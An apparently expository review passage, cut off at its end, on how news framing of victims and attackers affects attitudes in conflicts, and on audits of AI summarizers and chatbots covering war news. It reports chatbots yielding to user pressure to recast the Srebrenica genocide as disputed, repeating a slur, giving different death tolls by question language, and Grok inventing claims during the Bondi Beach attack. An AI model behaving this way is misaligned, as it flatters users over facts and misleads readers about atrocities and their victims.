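- A writer can name some of the dead ("Daro Venn, 19, and three other people died") or none of them ("Four people died").
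- The attacker can be the subject of the verb ("Police say youths stabbed a trader") or be missing ("A trader died in clashes").
- The attacker's group can appear ("Police say Odal youths stabbed a trader") or not ("Police say youths stabbed a trader").
- The report can describe a single incident ("Four people died at a market") or include its background ("Four people died at a market where the town had just doubled stall fees").

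Victim salience is how prominently and in how much detail a report presents the people harmed. Names and personal details increase it. A 60-word summary has room for perhaps one name, so the system writing it must choose one victim to name or name none.

### Whose dead have names

People tend to feel more compassion for one person than for many, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people donated more to help a single child who needed expensive treatment than to help a group of children with the same needs.

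*Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) examined which victims of the war in Gaza received this personal treatment. The study collected more than 14,000 articles from the year that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. A language model identified the references to civilians and classed each as a story about an individual or a statement about a group.

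| | Individual stories per 100 group references: Israelis | Individual stories per 100 group references: Palestinians |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 16 | 8 |
| BBC | 20 | 12 |
| CNN | 13 | 9 |
| Al Jazeera English | 7 | 9 |

In a statistical model, references to Palestinians were less likely than references to Israelis to be about an individual at three news outlets. The odds were 41% lower at the New York Times, 29% lower at CNN and 15% lower at the BBC. Al Jazeera showed no significant difference. The BBC's raw figures suggest a 40% gap, so the estimated size of its imbalance depends heavily on the method.

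AlShebli and colleagues do not claim that journalists did this on purpose. Foreign reporters could enter Gaza only occasionally and under Israeli military control, which must have made it harder to interview bereaved families there. But a system that summarizes these articles starts from the same imbalance, whatever caused it.

AlShebli and colleagues also compared the number of stories about deaths and injuries on each side. Al Jazeera ran about eight Palestinian stories for every Israeli one, while the three Western outlets ran roughly equal numbers. There were about 20 Palestinian casualties for every Israeli one. The researchers accept that a sudden attack at the start of a war will attract extra attention, but argue that this can't explain near-equal coverage over a whole year.

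If an assistant tries to sound balanced by giving each side's losses one sentence, readers may assume that the losses were similar. No formula gives the right amount of coverage per death, and even Al Jazeera's coverage was far from proportional, but a summary can at least state both death tolls.

News outlets close to a conflict can be more one-sided. Levy, Shayo and Yanay (2025), in *Paying Not to Know*, classified the top headlines on Ynet, a leading Israeli news site, and Al Jazeera, a pan-Arab network, over the first year of the war. About 24% mentioned civilian victims from the outlet's own side, and only 4–6% mentioned civilian victims from the other. Someone who read only one of these sites would have seen many true reports but learned little about the other side's civilian victims.

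### Who did it

*Audience reactions to peace journalism* (Thiel and Kempf, 2014), a German experiment, used three headlines for the same Israeli military operation in Gaza. "Israel Kills Dozens of Palestinians" presents Israel as the attacker. "Israel Cracks Down on Constant Fire by Militant Palestinians" also has Israel as its subject, but presents the operation as a response. "Dozens of Dead and Injured in Battles" names no attacker, which is suitable when nobody knows who fired but leaves out information readers need to judge what happened when reporters do know.

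A writer also has to decide how large a group to blame. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Nation or The Leader?*, showed 301 Americans six headlines about the war in Ukraine. Half read headlines such as "Russia invades Ukraine", and half read the same headlines with "Putin" in place of "Russia". On a scale from −4 to +4, the average impression of the Russian people was −2.17 in the "Russia" group and −1.60 in the "Putin" group, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

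The effect also appeared outside the West. In China, 300 participants read that either "the US" or "Biden" was pouring fuel on the fire by sending military aid to Ukraine. Impressions of Americans fell by 1.35 points among those who read "the US" and by 1.06 points among those who read "Biden".

Readers seem to know that a leader and a people are different, but they don't seem to think of it unless prompted. When Wang and colleagues asked participants for their impression of Putin before asking about Russians, the choice of headline no longer made a significant difference. Showing participants both versions of each headline and asking which was more accurate also helped. An assistant might get some of this benefit by saying who ordered an attack, though these studies didn't test summaries like that. "Putin" isn't always the better word, because an invasion takes many people and some attacks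 have wide public support.

These participants gave their impressions just after reading. The researchers also looked at 149,099 replies to news posts on Twitter. Of the replies to "Russia" posts, 1.34% were negative about Russians, compared with 0.69% of replies to "Putin" posts. These replies are closer to ordinary behavior, but the two kinds of post may have differed in other ways or attracted different readers.

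The attacker's identity also affects how much attention an attack gets. In *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2018) studied coverage of all 136 terrorist attacks in the United States from 2006 to 2015. Attacks by Muslims received 357% more coverage than other attacks, after adjusting for deaths, the type of target and whether police made an arrest. Attacks by Muslims made up 12.5% of the total and received half of the coverage, according to Our World in Data's *Why do some terrorist attacks receive more media attention than others?*

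That is about 17 attacks, so a few heavily covered ones could account for much of the gap. Still, someone who judged the threat by the news could easily conclude that Muslims commit half of terrorist attacks in the United States. Kearns and colleagues suggest that this helps explain public fear of Muslim terrorists, but they measured only coverage. An AI system that treats the number of articles about an event as a sign of its importance would repeat this distortion.

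### Prejudice far from the fighting

News of a distant conflict may also affect how people treat neighbors who share a religion with one of the sides. *How the Israel-Palestine Conflict Has Shaped Islamophobia and Antisemitism* (Goetz, 2026) describes a pilot experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 360 American adults. Each read an invented social media post about a violent incident. The post was pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian, more neutral, or about something unrelated to the conflict. Participants then chose between two babysitters at a time on what they believed was a new app. The babysitters differed in price, experience and religion, which participants could infer from their names and volunteer work.

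People who had read about the conflict discriminated more against Muslim babysitters, whichever side the post favored. Some groups also discriminated more against Jewish babysitters, but this result was weaker and less consistent. Goetz considers the sample too small for firm conclusions and plans a much larger survey. If the result holds up, neutral wording by itself will not prevent this kind of harm, because the subject alone causes it.

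Choosing a babysitter is closer to real discrimination than answering a question about prejudice, but it is far from violence. Recorded hate incidents against American Jews and Muslims rose sharply after October 7, 2023, but we can't tell how much the news coverage contributed, because the war and the coverage began at the same time.

### Galtung's war and peace journalism

Galtung combines several of these choices in his distinction between war journalism and peace journalism. War journalism concentrates on attacks and on who is winning. It counts visible damage such as deaths and ruined buildings, quotes leaders, and treats the conflict as "us" against "them". Peace journalism gives more space to causes and possible solutions, to less visible harm such as trauma, and to ordinary people on every side.

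Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, collected about 22,000 English-language articles on the Israel–Palestine conflict from October 2023 to February 2024. The articles came from outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Middle East, excluding Israeli and Palestinian outlets. They then instructed a language model to look for signs of war and peace journalism in 9,000 of the articles.

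Signs of war journalism were more common than signs of peace journalism in all three regions. Leaders appeared far more often than ordinary people. In American articles, the most frequent word in passages about leaders was "president", which appeared 861 times, while the most frequent word in passages about ordinary people was "civilian", which appeared 24 times.

The study also used software to identify who did what in descriptions of attacks. American and British outlets cast Hamas as the attacker more often than they cast Israel, while Middle Eastern outlets did the reverse. Middle Eastern outlets prominently portrayed Palestinians as victims, while Western outlets did so for Israeli citizens, hostages and Jews.

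The general finding that war journalism dominates is of limited use, because Kaur and Arora count words such as "attacks" and "killings" as signs of it, and any honest report on those months had to use such words. They do not measure how much peace journalism the events allowed. They also acknowledge that language models can bias the analysis. The regional differences are harder to dismiss, because media in all three regions were covering the same war.

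### The same event in a war frame and a peace frame

Thiel and Kempf tested whether these frames change how readers understand an event. They gave 394 Germans an article about either a Palestinian suicide bombing in Tel Aviv or the Israeli operation in Gaza. The article used either a pro-Israeli war frame, a pro-Palestinian war frame, or a peace frame that described the burden on both sides. Participants then wrote about the events in their own words.

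Among people who read an article with a peace frame, 36% wrote essays with a conciliatory emphasis, such as on negotiation or victims from both sides, compared with 26% for the pro-Palestinian war frame and 19% for the pro-Israeli one. However, half of all participants wrote almost nothing about the article they had read.

Which event people read about mattered about as much as the frame. Of those who read about the Israeli operation, 34% wrote conciliatory essays, compared with 20% of those who read about the Palestinian bombing. The two events differ in many ways, so we can't tell exactly what caused the gap. But it suggests that which attack an assistant mentions could matter as much as its tone.

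An essay that a reader writes about an article shows how they understood it, but not what they want done about the conflict. Thiel and Kempf reviewed seven earlier experiments that measured attitudes, and only three found that a peaceful or critical frame shifted them as intended. One of the three had 26 participants, all Israeli students. When Kempf repeated it with 227 German students, he did not find the effect. Möckel showed Germans the model television reports that Lynch and McGoldrick had made to demonstrate the two styles. The peace version did not make viewers less inclined to excuse violence.

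Supporters of peace journalism can point to a larger project, *Audience Responses to Peace Journalism* (2016), which combines results from Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and Mexico. Researchers showed audiences a war version and a peace version of television news, and concluded that the peace version prompted viewers to consider nonviolent responses. Lynch and McGoldrick set this as the aim of peace journalism, but it is a modest step for people who are under attack.

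One part of Galtung's scheme, explaining why people attack, may deserve more attention than the scheme as a whole. *A fundamental cognitive bias increases support for violence against civilians* reports research with 2,462 people during the fighting in Gaza and Israel. Participants tended to overestimate how far hatred motivated the other side's attacks and to underestimate defensive motives. Those who did this more were more likely to support violence against civilians, even after the researchers adjusted for ideology and other factors.

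This result is a reason to test whether a fuller explanation would reduce support for violence. The result doesn't prove this, because supporting violence could also lead people to see hatred in their enemies. If a source reports that Odal youths had heard a rumor of a Maren raid, a summary could mention this without presenting the rumor as true, though some bereaved Marens would still see it as an excuse.

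### Reading about the other side's victims

People often avoid news about victims from the other side, which makes its effects hard to observe in daily life, so Levy and colleagues paid people to read it. In spring 2024, they showed Israeli Jews and Jordanian Arabs headlines of CNN articles about civilian victims and promised a reward for passing a quiz on one of the articles. Participants stated the most they would pay to read each article before the quiz.

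Both groups offered less for articles about the other side's victims, even though they thought those articles would help them more with the quiz. The gap was 35–50% of what they would pay for a neutral article. Avoiding sadness does not explain this, because people offered more for articles they expected to upset them. The most common reason they gave was that members of their group ought to read certain things.

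The researchers then set the price at random, usually so low that the participant would read the article or so high that they almost certainly would not. This let them measure the effect of reading it. At the start, 30% of the Israelis felt sorry for Gazan civilians. An article about Gazan victims raised this by seven percentage points compared with an article about Israeli victims. It also made people more likely to say that Israel should take civilian suffering into account when fighting, and to donate to a charity that worked in Gaza as well as Israel. The effects were not significantly smaller among people who had wanted to avoid the article.

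Part of the seven points may have come from the article about Israeli victims, which could have reduced sympathy for Gazans. Unlike users of an assistant, the participants also had a financial reason to read carefully. Levy and colleagues still provide the best evidence here that news can change the feelings and policy views of people on one side of a war while it is being fought.

Breslawski and Koos (2025) found that news reports about the humanitarian situation in Gaza raised Israelis' support for humanitarian aid by five percentage points, an effect of similar size. Neither result shows that anyone became less willing to see Gazans killed.

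Stories unrelated to the conflict may meet less resistance. In two experiments with 103 and 670 Israeli Jews, Gubler, Halperin and Hirschberger (2015), in *Humanizing the Outgroup in Contexts of Protracted Intergroup Conflict*, found that an expression of empathy between the groups could make people more willing to accept the other group's humanity when it concerned suffering that was unrelated to the conflict and neither side's fault. For example, a Maren newspaper might report that Odals had sent condolences after a flood. A news assistant could pass on that story, but the story would not answer a user's question about the market fight.

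### Reminders of one's own victims

People with competitive victimhood believe their own group has suffered more than the other, and some deny that the other group suffered at all. Those with inclusive victimhood recognize that both groups have suffered.

In *Collective Victimhood and Responsibility Attributions*, Zahreddine, Licata and colleagues (2026) studied these beliefs in Lebanon, where Christian and Muslim factions fought a civil war from 1975 to 1990. Each of 338 participants read about one event in which their own religious group was the victim and one in which it did the harm. For each event, they rated how much each group was a victim, from 1 to 10.

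| | Own group was the victim: own / other | Own group did the harm: own / other |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 8.2 / 4.4 | 5.3 / 6.7 |
| Muslims | 6.5 / 5.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |

The question was about the event just described, so ratings should differ between events, but the unequal gaps are a sign of bias. Christians rated themselves 3.8 points above Muslims when Christians were the victims, but rated Muslims only 1.4 points above themselves when Muslims were. The corresponding gaps for Muslim participants were 1.5 and 0.9. The gaps could also be unequal because one event was worse, but the pattern was strongest among people who identified closely with their religion. When their own group had done the harm, these participants saw both groups as victims to a similar degree and divided the blame about equally.

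Zahreddine and colleagues did not ask about support for violence, but other experiments come a little closer to measuring it. In research by Bilali that Zahreddine's team cites, people judged their own group's violence more justifiable after a reminder of its past suffering. In another experiment, Jewish Canadians whom researchers had prompted to think about the Holocaust accepted less collective guilt for harm to Palestinians, partly because they were more inclined to see Palestinian terrorism as the cause of the conflict. A reminder of their own group's dead can therefore change what readers see as the cause of a conflict, even when the text makes no claim about causes.

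*The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood* describes a survey of 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them descendants of Holocaust survivors. A family history of persecution had little to do with attitudes toward other groups. The belief that Jews and Israelis as a people have been victims throughout history predicted intolerance better. Schools teach this history, and news about new attacks may reinforce that belief, though the researchers examined textbooks rather than news.

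Memory of past suffering can also make people more generous. Branscombe, Wohl and Warner argue in *Remembering Historical Victimization* (2016) that it can lead to either conflict or reconciliation. In *Appeals to shared suffering* (2025), Reinhardt and Whitehouse tested a politician's speech about the suffering of both Israelis and Palestinians on 159 Muslim and Jewish Americans. The speech increased trust in the other side and openness to friendship with its members, and some of the effect remained three days later. The participants lived thousands of miles from the war, however, and a politician's speech is different from a news summary. Presenting suffering as shared can also hide how unequal it was, and AlShebli and colleagues criticize Western coverage for hiding this.

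### One report, two audiences

Suppose an assistant tells users about Daro Venn, the young trader, and quotes his mother. An Odal who had thought of the Marens only as a mob may feel sorry for her, while a Maren may want revenge for his death. The report can have either effect even if every word is true, as may have been the case with some of the atrocity reports on RTLM.

Ushomirsky, Hasson and colleagues write in *Increasing Perceived Outgroup Heterogeneity Following Exposure to Extreme Violence* that exposure to political violence often increases support for retaliation and makes the other group's members seem alike. News about the other group's victims may not produce sympathy. According to Saguy, Szekeres and colleagues in *Awareness of Intergroup Help Can Rehumanize the Out-Group*, people who learn that their own group has harmed another sometimes dehumanize the victims to justify the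 harm. An Odal who reads that Odals killed the trader could respond by thinking less of Marens.

People within one group can also react in opposite ways. *Is exposure to conflict‐related violence associated with less intergroup empathy?* reports that among Jewish Israelis, high exposure to the conflict's violence was associated with less empathy for individuals on the other side in right-wing participants, but more in left-wing ones. This finding is a correlation and concerns exposure to violence rather than to news about it.

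Even a conciliatory article may provoke a backlash. In the German experiment, about 9% of the essays took the Palestinian side by arguing about the conflict in general rather than the article. All of their writers had favored the Palestinians beforehand, and 62% of them had read an article with a peace frame, compared with a third of all participants. This amounts to roughly 22 people, so it is only weak evidence of a backlash.

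None of these studies gave the same report to both sides of a war and compared their wish for revenge. Levy and colleagues came closest, but they couldn't recruit enough Jordanians to compare attitudes. Until a study makes that comparison, a developer can't assume that a story which makes one side less vengeful has no harmful effect on the other. If the interview with the trader's mother lowered support for retaliation by five points among Odals and raised it by five among Marens, a test that averaged the responses of equal numbers of each would show no effect.

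## How AI systems alter news about conflict

The experiments on slurs, victims and causes used texts that researchers wrote or selected, and AI systems may not produce similar texts when they handle real news. Researchers test this with audits, in which they give a system many articles or questions and check its output against the sources. Most audits cover news in general, but some include separate results for wars or questions about particular attacks.

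### Anger and fear in browser summaries

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser can all summarize the page a user has open. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. Software prompted all three browsers to summarize every article, producing 41,331 summaries. Language models and other software rated the articles and summaries for anger, fear, negativity and political bias.

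| | Articles with this quality whose summaries had less of it | Articles without it whose summaries had it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

These are averages, and the browsers differed. Edge reduced anger in 73% of angry articles, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%.

The sample included 1,234 articles about Israel and the Middle East and 557 about Russia and Ukraine. The browsers reduced anger at similar rates on every topic, from 51% to 63%. On the Middle East, however, they introduced fear into 20% of the articles that had none and reduced it in 18% of those that had some. These percentages apply to groups of different sizes, since 78% of articles across all topics expressed fear. If the Middle East articles had the same mix, 100 of them would yield about 14 summaries with less fear and four with new fear.

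Xia and colleagues read summaries of 70 articles for which all three browsers had introduced fear. The summaries usually stated a threat or criticism more directly than the article had, with fewer qualifications and less context, rather than inventing a threat. One article began with the news that a fire was under control and then went back to its start, but the summaries began with the fire breaking out. A summary of the market fight could likewise open with the stabbing and leave the elders' appeal for calm to the end or omit it.

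In a sample of 100 texts, the language model's ratings matched a human's 80% of the time for anger and 74% of the time for fear. Random rating errors can't explain the gap between 56.1% and 2.3%, because they would also make anger seem to appear in many calm articles. They could explain more of the results for fear. Human editors may also remove some anger when they shorten a text, because a summary has less room for angry remarks, but the audit did not compare the browsers with human editors.

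The results on political bias are weak evidence of which side of a war benefits. Among articles on the Middle East, 45% of left-leaning ones received more neutral summaries, compared with 33% of right-leaning ones. But the rating instructions defined left and right by American views on subjects such as taxes, immigration and abortion, and did not mention sympathy for Israelis or Palestinians.

The audit also left out some of the most partisan material. The browsers consistently declined to summarize Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two right-wing sites, so the researchers dropped both.

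### Framing without anger

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that larger AI models often framed the news more than human writers did. The study examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC articles.

Three language models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning it steered readers toward one interpretation, for example by assigning blame or using evaluative words. One human-written summary said a study had found that South African sellers passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. An AI summary of the same article said a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

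Experts then checked 320 of the AI summaries. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and thought that 16.3% of the summaries labeled "not framed" were framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the language models judging the summaries called 60 out of 100 framed, the corrected number would be 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53. The corrected rate for human writers on political news was roughly the same, and nearly all the more capable models writing summaries exceeded it. But the experts checked only AI summaries, so the comparison assumes that the judging models make the same mistakes on human writing.

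The two audits can both be right because they measured different things. Xia and colleagues compared a summary with the whole article and looked for particular emotions and partisan leanings. Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with a human-written sentence about the same article and looked for any interpretation. "Four people died in a fight at a market where the town had just doubled stall fees" contains no anger, but it would probably count as framed because it hints at a cause. A summary can therefore be calmer than its source and still interpret the event more than a journalist's summary would.

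Pastorino and Moosavi recorded only whether a summary was framed, so a sentence that blames the Odals and one that blames the stall fees would count the same. They also found that models with extra training on BBC summaries framed the news less often, by about 8 to 19 percentage points. This suggests that developers can change how often a model frames the news.

### How often summaries are wrong

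Xia and colleagues also split each summary into sentences and checked them against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 14.7%.

This seems much better than the result in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers, and a problem of any size in 81%.

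Much of the difference arises because one study counted sentences and the other counted whole answers. Xia and colleagues checked 90 browser summaries by hand and found that the articles did not support 163 of the 880 sentences, or nearly two per summary. In the full audit, 88% of Chrome's summaries, 75% of Edge's and 58% of Comet's had at least one unsupported sentence. The average, nearly three-quarters, is not far from the EBU's 81%.

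The assistants also had a harder task because, unlike the browsers, they had to find their own sources. Significant problems with sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim beside it, affected 31% of all the assistants' answers and 72% of Gemini's. Each journalist had asked the assistants to use reports from the journalist's own broadcaster where possible, and the EBU suspects that this request led Gemini to credit broadcasters without linking to anything they had published. Significant inaccuracies, which are closer to what Xia and colleagues measured, affected 20% of all answers.

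One of the EBU's 30 standard questions for AI assistants was "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" 46% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU suggests that assistants struggle with complicated timelines that involve several parties. This is a concern because readers who want to know who is to blame for an attack will ask this type of question.

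Most of the unsupported sentences in the browser audit were minor. Some added correct background that the article did not contain. But the most common error, in 51 of the 163 sentences, was attributing a claim to the wrong person or group. This often happened when a summary combined two statements, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". In an article about planned immigration raids in Chicago, one rights advocate gave details such as the number of agents, but the summary attributed them to both advocates and local officials. A similar error in the market story could make it seem that the elders of both groups endorsed the police officer's accusation.

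Made-up claims were rarer. They appeared in nine of the 880 sentences, each in a different summary, so 10% of the summaries had one.

Assistants sometimes drop the source of a claim. The EBU's journalists found that 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. Copilot, for example, presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs as undisputed. Among answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, including words that the speaker never said.

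### Languages and sources

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well six chatbots find news that is only hours old. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on six BBC regional news services, each in a different language. The best four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. Average accuracy was 16–17 percentage points lower in a one-day test without answer choices, and that test is a better guide to what users would experience.

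All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Their average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. They could write and reason in Hindi, but their searches often led them to English pages on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English sources that put the share at 10–12% and chose that answer instead. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site when answering Hindi questions.

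The researchers sent their questions from servers in the United States, which may have led search engines to favor English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local stories, and the chatbots did worse on local stories in every language, but this explains only part of the gap. If a riot breaks out in a small Indian town, reporters working in Hindi may be the first to learn who started it. An assistant that uses English sources could miss their reports or answer from a story about a different riot.

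Chatbots also relied on different outlets. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did and GPT-5 almost never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages, so a low figure may mean the company respects those limits rather than that its search is poor. For questions in Arabic, GPT-4o-mini cited Al Jazeera far more than any other site. A chatbot that draws mainly on one outlet could pass on any imbalance in that outlet's coverage of victims, even if it adds no bias of its own.

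Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5% of the chatbots' errors to not finding the right source. When the chatbots found it, they nearly always answered correctly. Developers who want fairer answers about a conflict may therefore gain more by improving access to local outlets than by further changing how the model writes.

### Questions that assume something false

People who ask about an attack often start from a rumor. Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to questions that contain a mistake by changing one detail in each of 100 questions about real news. For example, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine people who died. The altered question asked about the makeup of the group of six survivors, and one of the answer choices described the dead. For every question, the chatbot could also answer that it had too little information.

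| | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On unaltered questions, the same four chatbots scored 88–96%. The low scores partly reflect the test's format, since Claude often noticed the mistake but still picked a wrong answer. In an ordinary conversation, pointing out the mistake would at least give the user a reason to doubt the rest. GPT-5 accepted the mistake 64% of the time, which would leave the user without that warning.

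All the questions were in English, and the researchers designed them to mislead, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. But the same weakness could matter in a conflict. If the town's well is clean but a Maren asks why the Odals poisoned it, an assistant that responds by listing motives will strengthen the rumor, even if every motive comes from a real article.

### Slurs and requests for balance

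*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine versions of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI in conversations about real conflicts. One AI system played users such as journalists and aid workers, and another scored the chatbots' replies. Replies failed if, for example, they treated genocide denial as a legitimate opinion. The failure rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4.

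Most chatbots did much worse when users pressed them for balance on atrocities that courts or strong evidence had already established. Under this pressure, five of the nine failed in at least 80% of conversations. In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary so that it no longer opened by presenting the Srebrenica massacre as genocide. Grok 4 complied, even though international courts have ruled that the massacre was genocide. It made the summary calmer but less accurate by changing the title to refer to "the Srebrenica events" and moving the word "genocide" to a section on interpretations.

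Other conversations tested whether chatbots recognize slurs. In one, a user supposedly planning medical aid in Myanmar called the Rohingya "kalar", a degrading term, and complained that they were "claiming" to be Rohingya. Grok 4 did not object to the word and replied that their identity was "a point of contention", repeating the Myanmar government's position. It failed 60% of the conversations with slurs or coded language, while the best chatbots failed none.

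These percentages come from small numbers. Kryshtal used 15 basic scenarios and varied each in five ways, so 60% is nine conversations out of 15. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the conversations and was also one of the chatbots tested. It gave similar scores when it judged the same conversations five times, which shows that it was consistent but does not show that the scores were accurate. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample without seeing its ratings, and Kryshtal used their judgments to adjust the scoring rules.

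Chatbots did worst on Israel and Palestine and on Russia and Ukraine. Their results on Rwanda and its neighbors were among their best. Kryshtal suggests that models learn about older conflicts from scholars and tribunals but about current wars from competing news reports. If so, chatbots may be least reliable on the conflicts where their answers could still do harm. Kryshtal did not test this explanation or measure how readers responded.

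The slurs came from the user, so the results do not show whether an assistant summarizing an article would quote a slur, paraphrase it or adopt it. The audits of news summaries did not measure this either.

### Death tolls in Arabic and Hebrew

An AI assistant may give different answers about the same attack depending on the language of the question. University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* describes a 2024 study by Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel, who repeatedly asked ChatGPT how many people had died in 50 airstrikes. Its estimates were 34% higher on average in Arabic than in Hebrew. When asked about Israeli airstrikes on Gaza, ChatGPT mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and mentioned the killing of children six times as often.

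The researchers found the same pattern for Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. ChatGPT gave higher figures in Kurdish than in Turkish, and was more likely to deny that an airstrike had happened when asked in the attacker's language. Each side would therefore read an account closer to what its own media might say. Readers of a partisan newspaper usually know which side it takes, but few users would think to check an assistant's answer by asking again in the other side's language.

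These results are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since. *The Bias in the Machine*, by Ram, is the closest later work here. It audited three major chatbots on the war in Gaza, comparing answers in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and Israel, and in English from the United Kingdom. The chatbots gave different facts, used different sources and held different parties responsible depending on the language and place. They also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions spread disputed or misleading claims.

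Ram did not repeat the 50-airstrike test, so we can't tell whether the gap in death tolls has narrowed. Web search could close the gap if an assistant finds the same reports whatever the language of the question, or preserve it if Hebrew questions lead to Israeli sites and Arabic questions to Arab ones.

### Grok after the Bondi Beach attack

Audits can miss what happens in the first hours of a crisis, when false claims spread and reporters have confirmed little. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people celebrating Hanukkah at Bondi Beach in Sydney, in an attack apparently inspired by Islamic State. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* describes how unverified claims spread widely on social media during the attack. Many X users asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, what was happening.

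During the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, a man named Ahmed al Ahmed disarmed one of the attackers. According to The Sun Daily's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI spreads false claims about Australia mass shooting* (2025), Grok repeatedly misidentified him and described genuine footage of the struggle as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. It also wrote that one of the victims had staged their injuries. In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong*, Grok identified a man in a picture as an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage, and wrote that his family and several news organizations had confirmed this.

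Grok also told users that the rescuer was "Edward Crabtree". Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* traced this name to a news site registered on the day of the attack, whose articles seemed to be AI-generated. Grok gradually gave more accurate answers after users corrected it, but still sometimes named Crabtree.

These errors could affect how people saw the groups involved. Naming the man as Edward Crabtree hid the fact that someone with an Arabic name had risked his life to stop an attack on Jews. Calling a victim a fraud could make readers less sympathetic to the other victims. But the errors are not evidence that Grok's posts led to violence. To connect them with an attack, researchers would need to know who read the posts and what those people did next, and to separate Grok's influence from that of the false claims already circulating on X.

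Grok could have replied that nobody had confirmed the rescuer's name, but assistants seldom give such answers. In the EBU's study, they refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when it should have said "we don't know".

### Victims and attackers in AI summaries

The audits of news summaries did not record which victims a summary names or whom it presents as the attacker. The closest measure is what Xia and colleagues call personal tone, which covers both stories about individuals and the writer's own opinions. Browsers reduced personal tone in 72.7% of the articles that had it. They probably cut many stories about individual victims, but they may have cut mostly opinions, and the figure doesn't show whether they left out one side's victims more often.

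Suppose a newspaper profiles eight Marens and four Odals who died, and an AI system's summary has room for two names. If the system picks the people who appear first or at greatest length, it could name two Marens and no Odals, turning a two-to-one imbalance into a complete one. It could also name nobody, which would remove the imbalance but leave readers without any of the victims' names.

Researchers could find out what a summary changes by analyzing both the article and its summary with the methods that AlShebli and colleagues, and Kaur and Arora, have already used on news articles.

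### Results from older models

| | When the systems were tested | Main systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Summaries from 2024 or earlier | 27 models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and early versions of Claude |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3, Grok 4 |
| Xia and colleagues | February–March 2026 | Chrome, Edge and Comet browsers |
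| Kryshtal | April 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than any in this table, and error rates can fall quickly. When BBC journalists repeated their audit after about six months, the share of answers with significant problems had dropped from 51% to 37%. In Kryshtal's test, OpenAI's older small model failed 40% of conversations and its newer one failed 6%.

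Problems with sources may last longer, because even a better model can't use a report its search doesn't find. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, accuracy on English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. An assistant's account of a new attack will still depend on which local reports it can reach.

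## Whether readers' attitudes follow AI summaries

An audit can show that a summary is less angry than its source, as Xia and colleagues found, but it can't show whether readers become less hostile. Experiments have tested how AI summaries and rewrites affect readers' opinions on food, history and American politics. None of those described here measured how people felt about the groups involved after reading an AI summary of a war, a riot or an attack on a minority. The closest ones used conversations with AI about refugees and about political assassinations.

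### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, registered their main hypotheses in advance, then showed 2,004 American adults an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

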